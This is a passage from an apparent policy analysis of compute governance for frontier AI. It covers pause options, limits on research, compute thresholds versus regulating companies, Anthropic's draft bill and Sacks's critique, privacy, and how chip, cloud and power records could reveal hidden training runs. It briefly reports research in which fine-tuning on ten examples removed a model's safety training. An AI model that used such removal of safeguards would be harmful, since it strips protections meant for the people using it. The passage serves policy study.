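
and without an indicator, nobody knows *p*. It might be tiny because the danger is decades away, or because the option has already gone. Barnett's ratings suggest that some losses would be permanent, which is a good reason to take cheap precautions but a weaker one for expensive measures. If *p* were 5% and a chip register cost $100 million a year, the option would only have to be worth $2 billion. A halt that cost the economy $500 billion a year would need an option worth $10 trillion.

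Most of Barnett's recommendations are relatively inexpensive. He wants governments to find existing stockpiles of chips, require location checks in new ones, fund research on monitoring, collect reports from developers and start talks between the United States and China. Lead times are a better reason to begin this work early than the missing indicator. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research, although physical inspections could often substitute for those methods. A government that wants reliable monitoring in 2030 has to start well before then, wherever the point of no return lies.

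Other groups want to prepare the option to pause before deciding whether to use it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a "Compute Pause Button", but they take most of its mechanisms from MIRI and so provide little independent support. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

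Winter and Bullock also want to preserve options, but they differ on strict rules, arguing that governments are bad at predicting technology and that early rules are hard to change. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts, require reports from developers and protect whistleblowers, while leaving definitions to an agency that can update them. Barnett would do much of this too, but he would also limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them toward cloud services. This would burden those buyers now for a benefit that may never come.

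Early action could make the problem worse. Barnett himself warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A register built for safety testing would probably lead to less stockpiling than open preparations for a halt.

There is also a political objection. Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026) argues that every state would have a strong incentive to cheat on a pause, that nobody could enforce one against a large power, and that making it work would require worldwide surveillance of computing. On this view, better verification technology doesn't help much because the hard part is getting rival states to commit. Barnett's counterexample is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But the draft AI treaty would also give inspectors access to private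 companies' training code and data, a much greater demand than letting them count missiles.

### Whether governments could limit research

A compute cap does little to stop the research that makes it less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most current language models, on a single machine with eight older chips.

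These results are the main evidence that a halt needs research limits as well as compute limits, but they also show that research limits are hard to enforce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable. The figures may understate how much compute a secret laboratory would need, because Barnett's 2025 study counts only the experiments in each original paper and leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. The compute used to develop new methods has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use around 1,000 H100s.

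Scher describes 28 ways to verify or support limits on research, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Inspectors could also check the code of training runs in monitored data centers for unfamiliar methods. A hidden laboratory could still invent a better algorithm, but using it on a large monitored cluster would risk exposure.

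Imperfect limits on research could still make compute control work for much longer. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about a tenth each year instead of two-thirds. A hundredfold fall would take about 40 years instead of four. This depends on human researchers remaining necessary. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would still need chips, but it would no longer need scientists who might reveal it.

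Limits on research also face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that courts would treat classifying AI research as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, and would presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be difficult if it restricted research before the threat was obvious, as proponents of early action want. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more receptive to licenses for training and releasing models, although Congress would have to pass a new law. A license could require safety practices, but it wouldn't stop the research that gradually makes a compute threshold less effective.

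## The case against making compute the main basis of regulation

Barnett expects compute control to fail eventually, while other critics already object to it. Some think the size of a training run is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. That is an objection to compute thresholds, and a government could drop thresholds and still withhold chips from companies that break its rules. Critics who worry about privacy and concentrated power object to the control of chips itself, so a better threshold would only partly satisfy them.

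### Compute as a proxy for danger

The best-known criticism of thresholds is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She concludes that thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk.

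Her examples include small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters and beats Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. The difference in training compute is smaller than the difference in parameters, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the usual approximation, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24. Meta still got the better model with about a fifth of the compute, less than a year later. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Falcon 180B but not Llama 3 8B.

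Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but regulators can't use that to tell when the model will be able to help design a pathogen. When she wrote, no model in use met the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the 2023 US executive order, so the order rested on a belief about future models and did nothing about the harms of existing ones. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a threshold above every existing model gives regulators time to prepare, and Grok 4 passed this one within two years.

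Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but think Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they defend as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the government and test the model, and the test results help determine which precautions the model needs.

A filter has to be easy to apply early, and training compute is. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. The number of users is also informative, but nobody knows it before release. Compute is also fairly hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model if it keeps the same methods.

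Heim and Koessler are just as clear about what a compute threshold cannot do:

- It cannot determine which safety measures a model ultimately needs. Regulators may impose some precautions on the basis of compute alone, but should be able to lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.
- It cannot catch every dangerous model. Some models that take little compute could pose serious risks, and other laws have to deal with those.
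- It cannot tell which large models are harmless, so some developers will do tests that find nothing.
- It cannot stay at the same number forever, because methods, chips and society's defenses all change.
- It cannot support AI law as a whole. Most requirements on AI should not depend on training compute.

This defense supports a license that makes large runs conditional on testing. It gives much weaker support to the treaty that Barnett draws on, which would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP regardless of what tests might have found.

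Hooker's examples are also a weaker objection to using compute as an initial filter than to using it as the final measure of a model's risk. Llama 3 8B beat the previous year's large model, but Meta was training much larger models at the time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues more generally that the leading language models have consistently used the most compute. If new dangers appear first in the leading models, a high threshold will catch them at that point, though it may miss later models that pose the same dangers with less compute.

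*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics when it came out in 2024, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI had trained it to reason through a problem before answering. Such models perform better when they compute for longer, so *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold might become as capable as one above it.

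Heim and Koessler's advice on how to count compute is also out of date. They wanted regulators to count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training, the stage that produced o1's reasoning, used 10 to 20% of total compute. Many observers expected that share to grow. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, a developer that used half its compute for post-training could use twice the threshold in total and report that it had only just reached the threshold.

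### Regulating the company

OpenAI was already a leading developer when it released o1-mini, so a law that regulated the company would have covered the model regardless of its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this approach, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a FLOP threshold.

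They compare AI developers to banks. A drug normally stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each one separately. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and many of the risks come from the company's own conduct. A company might let a spy steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might combine a highly capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker one that has it. A single model's training compute is a poor guide to these risks.

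An entity-based rule also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, a compute-based rule has to specify whether the first model's compute counts. It also has to specify how to count a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release. Lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but different US states might answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold would have an incentive to favor the answer that kept it below. An entity-based rule would cover a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research, however compute was counted.

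A rule based on spending would also need definitions, because a company might book frontier research as work on its search engine or divide it among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They also expect such tricks to be obvious, since only five to ten US companies work at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for Google or OpenAI, but less so for a company nobody is watching.

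Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about dangerous models becoming cheap. If a company far behind the frontier could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger would miss it. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because the newest risks would come from them.

A large training run can stay under the $1 billion spending limit. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, so a small company that relied on published methods could do several in a year and stay under the limit. A run ten times larger, nearer the frontier of late 2026, would cost about $1.4 billion and exceed the limit by itself.

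Entity-based regulation would still need compute data to find a company that hides its research, because it relies on the company's own accounts. Private companies often don't publish their accounts, tax returns arrive after the year has ended, and a developer that conceals its research is unlikely to report what the research cost. The best clue to such a project may be that someone has bought or rented thousands of chips, which a government would learn from a chip register or cloud records. The government wouldn't need these records to identify the five to ten well-known companies. Once a company is covered, the threat of losing its chips works the same way regardless of what triggered the coverage.

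LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that compute thresholds combined with other measures are better than company-level triggers for now, but stresses that lawmakers must be able to update the thresholds easily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that US bills often pair a high training-compute threshold with a test of training cost or revenue, so the two approaches are already mixed in practice.

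### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^25 operations to train, including fine-tuning and other later changes, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). It has two tiers and a revenue test of $500 million. Its compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's.

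David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the threshold the next day. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes in part, he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

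His arithmetic is sound. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour, which a well-funded startup can afford. A $20 million safety assessment would more than double the cost of the model. The number of models above the threshold is also growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. So even a threshold ten times higher would soon cover far more models than there are frontier companies.

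Anthropic (2026) had explained the threshold in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It based the scope on how much training it understood a potentially dangerous model to require, rather than on the size of today's largest models. It also warned that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. If that compute falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2024 takes about 10^25 now. On this reasoning, a threshold that looks low compared with the frontier could still be too high.

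But the framework would have exempted most of the startups Sacks worries about. It applied only to developers that exceeded 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. The leaked draft defines a frontier developer by compute alone, so the definition can include a startup with no revenue. Sacks's complaint about that definition is fair, and Anthropic had already published a way to fix it.

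But under this fix, a company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending could train a very large model without being covered. If it competed with the leading developers, the alignment tax would no longer apply to all of them.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests another option, which is to replace static thresholds with dynamic ones. A law could, for example, set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would be about 10^26 FLOP today if Sacks's figure for the frontier is right, and it would rise as developers trained larger models. Companies that stayed well behind the frontier would never reach it.

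A compute threshold should rise with the frontier if its purpose is to stop rivals from undercutting careful developers, since only companies near the frontier can undercut anyone. It should fall as methods improve if its purpose is to catch any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a threshold in both directions. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and Sacks and Anthropic are mostly arguing about different ones. A law could set two thresholds, requiring a short notification and a test for specific dangers above the lower one and full licensing above the higher one.

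### Privacy and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues themselves describe how compute governance could do harm. Monitoring could expose people's private use of computers. Reports on chips and training runs could reveal business secrets or military plans if someone leaked or stole them. Controls could make computing more expensive for useful work. And a government that decides who gets compute could use that power to hurt its opponents or help favored companies.

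They propose several limits:

- Leave small amounts of compute, and chips for purposes other than AI, outside the rules.
- Develop ways to check compliance that reveal as little as possible, and use them.
- Control compute only where the danger justifies acting before any harm has happened.
- Review regularly which chips the controls cover.
- Give the people and companies affected procedural protections, such as clear rules and a way to challenge decisions.

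Exempting small amounts of compute probably protects privacy the most. A license requirement above 10^26 FLOP would apply to companies that rent or own tens of thousands of chips, which no private person does. A rule that covered clusters as small as 16 H100s, as in MIRI's proposed treaty, would affect universities, hospitals and small businesses. The privacy objection therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and it becomes more serious if better algorithms lead regulators to lower that threshold.

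The cloud provider that checks a developer's plans may also be its competitor, so a high threshold doesn't protect business secrets in the same way. A startup might reasonably hesitate to tell Google about its next training run, particularly if Google could delay the run by questioning the paperwork. Much of this problem would go away if the developer gave the details only to the regulator and showed the provider only a valid license.

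Concentrated political power is harder to limit, because the scheme depends on the power to refuse compute. Anthropic's draft bill shows how difficult the balance is, although it covers blocking finished models, not access to chips. To suspend a model, initially for 45 days, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the court would decide every question without deference to the department and would have to consider the harm from blocking the model. He reads the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself after being targeted by "a capricious executive branch".

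Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but he accepted that the standard for using it can't be so high that the government never does. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

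This conflict is less severe for compute licenses. Delay in blocking a finished model is dangerous to the public because people may already be using it while a court considers the case. A developer appealing a refused license has no chips and no new model, so delay mainly costs it money. A compute license can therefore come with a full right of appeal without much loss of safety. The safeguards that Anthropic's June framework lists for blocking models would fit a license too. For instance, the agency could act only on violations named in the law and would have to treat all developers alike.

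Appeals work only where courts are independent, though, and they do nothing for developers in countries that have no say in the rules. They would also be too slow for a company whose rivals are already training. A government that wanted to hurt one developer could do nearly as much damage by delaying its license with three months of extra questions as by refusing it. A legal deadline for licensing decisions would help prevent such delays.

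### Whether restriction makes AI less safe

Restrictions might also drive people toward AI that nobody supervises. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes this argument mainly about open-weight models, partly using evidence from chip export controls. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the perspective of countries that can't train frontier models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, so downloadable models are one of the few ways most other countries can have advanced AI of their own. Gomes expects that if richer countries restrict access without offering an alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules.

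He cites three pieces of evidence. US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. DeepSeek produced a strong open-weight reasoning model despite export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

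This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions made anyone less safe, which depends on what would have happened without them. At $25,000 each, $160 million buys about 6,400 chips, which would take well over a year to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run. Without controls, the buyers could have ordered as many chips as they could afford. DeepSeek might have trained a stronger model with more chips. The survey is about office workers using chatbots against company policy, which has little to do with who can train a frontier model.

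A simple calculation shows what Gomes's argument would need. Let *d* be the share of restricted activity that moves somewhere unsupervised, and let *k* be how many times more dangerous it is there. Restriction increases the total risk only if

$$d \times k > 1$$

If one-tenth of the activity moves, it has to become more than ten times as dangerous. For large training runs, *d* is probably small, because few developers can assemble 32,000 chips in secret. For running a model that anyone can download, *d* may be close to 1, since Gomes notes that free software now runs compressed versions of such models on consumer hardware. His argument is therefore much stronger against bans on using published models than against licenses for frontier training. It also applies more to export controls, which deny chips based on the buyer's location, than to a safety rule under which anyone who does the tests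 can get chips.

Another of Gomes's points does count against rules based on training compute. He cites research in which training a model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, removed much of its safety training. The researchers did this with a closed OpenAI model as well as an open-weight one. No compute threshold could catch a change that small. A license could require the original developer to test how easily others can remove the model's safeguards, and to keep its weights private if they can do so very easily, but this would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

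Gomes's own solution also relies on compute. He wants chips that can prove what they are running, so that developers can share models widely while the hardware enforces the rules. Much of that hardware doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies on-chip metering, a count of the chip's operations that its owner couldn't alter, as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years for them to become widespread. Until then, Gomes's second-best option is monitored cloud services, with subsidized access for those who can't afford it. Apart from the subsidy, this is close to what supporters of know-your-customer rules propose.

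## Whether compute records can reveal every frontier developer

A compute license binds only the developers a regulator can find, and the company that trains on a chip is often not the one that bought it. For example, xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and a register of owners would list all of them under SpaceX.

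### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google alone has about a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies together have just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, then divides them among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates, capital spending and its own study of large data centers.

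Even the total is uncertain, because chip companies often don't publish exact sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes that the sales data come from financial reports and analysts. The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains frontier models, so Epoch AI estimates use separately. In May 2026 it estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives more careful figures for the same date. The last column below divides each median by 32,000 H100s, the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

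| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Runs of 10^26 FLOP it could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 49 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 37 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 31 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 19 |

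The medians add up to 6.1 million, about 31% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, because data centers take time to install chips. The five had between 38% and 51% of that running total. The rest of the world's AI compute probably goes to smaller language-model developers, open-weight models that other companies run, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements, among other things.

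The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this figure into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the first estimate. The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

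Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves cloud customers. Epoch AI has to guess how much of each half goes to DeepMind models, and the resulting range spans 1.5 million chips, enough for 48 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Google DeepMind is already known to be a frontier developer, but public data can't show how many large models it is training.

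### One run among 20 million chips

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 0.16% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so a regulator would have to account for more than 99.84% of them to rule out a single undeclared run of that size. If the developer spread the run over a year on 8,000 chips, that share would rise to 99.96%. Missing chips wouldn't necessarily be suspicious, because 4 to 8 million had been sold but probably not yet switched on. Those chips could supply 125 to 250 of the 90-day runs.

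The largest runs are much easier to notice. If David Sacks is right that the leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, one run needs 320,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 1.6% of the world's supply, and the chips cost about $8 billion and need about 450 megawatts of power. Companies that can afford this also attract attention when they raise money from investors, sign large cloud contracts and advertise their products. OpenAI, for example, has around a billion users.

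A new developer at the 10^26 threshold may have no product and no public profile. A training run of that size needs about 45 megawatts with H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 chip would reduce this to about 26 megawatts, because by Epoch AI's figures it has 2.53 times the computing power of an H100 and uses 1.44 times the electricity, including the rest of the server.

How much this matters depends on why the regulator wants to find the developer. A company that hopes to take customers from OpenAI has to release its model eventually, and then everyone knows about it. It can avoid a training license once, but it will have trouble avoiding one for its next model. A project that never releases anything could avoid the license repeatedly. It wouldn't undercut careful companies in the market, but it could still build something dangerous.

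The leading developers may come to use most of the world's AI compute, but that wouldn't make the remainder easy to search. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic increase their combined share from 20% to 80% in five years while the world's stock triples annually. Everyone else would then have about 60 times as much computing power as they do today, even though their share would have fallen from 80% to 20%.

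### How many developers have crossed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, France's Mistral, the Chinese companies Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei, and Saudi Aramco, an oil company. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models had also taken that much compute.

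Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 was at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI marked the Claude estimate as speculative. So xAI had almost certainly crossed the higher threshold, and Anthropic may have.

The numbers are certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. If each developer has nearly three such models, as on the 2025 list, 30 models would mean about eleven developers. This is a rough guess, since larger runs are probably concentrated in fewer companies. But each of the five developers in the table above had enough chips a year ago for at least 19 such runs at once, so all five have very likely crossed the threshold by now.

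Epoch AI found these models by searching recent releases, performance rankings and popular downloads. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred training compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP could easily appear to exceed the 10^26 threshold. For some models, including OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI gave no figure. A search of published models also can't find a developer that publishes nothing, which is the main reason to want records of compute.

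### What each kind of evidence shows

**Chip sales records** have the broadest coverage because they identify the buyer, whether it is a cloud company, a startup or a ministry. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centers. Without any new technology, inspectors could start with owners' declarations, count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. But sales records become less reliable each time someone resells a chip, and they don't show what anyone is training.

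**Cloud customer records** link chips to the company using them. For instance, they would show that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 and for how many hours. They omit developers that own their hardware and understate the compute used by developers with several providers.

Electricity use gives a rough measure of a site's size, but how much computing power it supports depends on the chips inside. A hundred megawatts of computing equipment could run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 121,000 H100s. Other utility customers also use that much power, including ordinary data centers with few AI chips.

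**Satellite images and permits** can reveal a new site long before anyone trains a model there. Epoch AI uses them to track the construction, power and computing capacity of large data centers. But images of a roof and its cooling equipment don't show who is renting the chips inside, and they are less useful for finding small sites and converted buildings. A government that was looking for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at one location could probably find it, because the run would need three times as many chips as the sites that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find.

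**Staff and whistleblowers** can explain what a run is for and whether the developer did its safety tests, which none of the other sources show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well and point out that both have strong precedents. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so outsiders might notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret program. But this evidence depends on somebody being willing to talk, so it would be unwise to count on it in a country that imprisons people for talking.

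The sources are more useful together. If sales records show that a little-known company bought 30,000 chips and no declared data center has them, an investigator can ask where they are. To avoid such questions, a developer would have to hide its purchases, electricity use and staff all at once.

### Private data centers, armies and foreign owners

Google, Meta and SpaceX own data centers and can train models without renting compute. Regulators know who these companies are, so the difficulty is checking what they report. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center logs its jobs and a verifier checks the log, partly by rerunning samples of the work. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

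The log would have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use less than 1% of its chip-hours. A verifier working between rival states would also need a computing facility that both sides trusted with the owner's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A national regulator checking a company under its own law should find this easier, because it can demand documents and punish false ones.

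Military projects are harder to check because governments may keep inspectors out of military data centers. Barnett points out that even a state with no secret program would have trouble proving that to a rival without opening those sites. An army that trains its own models doesn't take customers from companies that pay for safety work. But a government that suspects another country's army of training models has a reason to exempt its own developers from anything that slows them down.

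Some owners are outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Chinese companies own 5% of the world's AI compute, about a million H100-equivalents, which is enough for some 31 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, so American suppliers' records cover a shrinking share of China's compute. Without an agreement, US regulators would learn about Chinese developers mainly from published models and intelligence work.

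### Telling training from inference

Even a complete list of who uses chips wouldn't show who is training a frontier model, because developers also use chips to run experiments and serve users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes large AI companies spending heavily on experiments to find the best training methods. A developer with 100,000 chips might be doing one run that needs a license, hundreds of small ones, or none.

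Regulators could try to classify the work from outside. Scher and Thiergart think power measurements would probably be too easy for a government to manipulate if it wanted to deceive inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of job looks like on those particular machines.

Training has also come to look more like inference. Developers teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. Writing the attempts is inference. When the startup Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 this way, the machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as the machines updating the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A monitor that looked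 at each machine separately could have labeled 80% of the run's compute as inference.

Restricting what the chips can do is a more promising option than guessing what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the updates exchanged during training. Inspectors would need to visit the site but not read any code. Such limits would suit data centers whose owners have promised to run only finished models, but not a cloud company that wants to offer the same chips for training later.

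### Training across separate sites

Most of this evidence is easiest to use when a developer trains in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways that is changing. In distributed training, one developer coordinates several data centers. OpenAI used this method for GPT-4.5 and Google used it for Gemini 1.5, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. In decentralized training, many participants contribute chips over the internet and no central organization is in charge. No project has fully achieved decentralized training, but several have come close.

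Both rely on copying the model. Each site trains its own copy on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what they have learned. Conventional training does this after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. A method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) lets each site take many steps first. If *R* sites start from shared parameters θ and site *r* arrives at θ_r, the new shared parameters are

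$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\theta - \theta_r)$$

where α controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 1, this is just the average of the sites' results.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run of this kind for which the developers have published full details. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Participants took 30 training steps between exchanges and compressed their updates 146-fold, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full updates after every step.

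Covenant-72B performed about as well as an older, conventionally trained model of similar size. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which had almost twice as much training data. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that people would have been happy to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

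The run was also small. By the usual approximation it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of a 10^26 threshold and 1/1,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. About 20 participants contributed at a time, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, or around 18 H100-equivalents. Each participant's hardware would have been just large enough to require registration under MIRI's proposed treaty.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports early results from training a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, on single chips spread around the world. The run reached about 65% of the training speed of an equivalent data center. These early results show that the method works at this size, but not yet that it produces a good model.

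Google's experiments are more relevant to the largest developers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing networks can provide. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The method can also combine different generations of chips. A company with older hardware in several places could therefore use all of it to train one model, and the size of the run would not be apparent from any single building.

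### How far decentralized training could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year, but that decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends held, decentralized runs would reach the frontier in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. The largest active network it found would need three and a half years to complete 10^26 FLOP.

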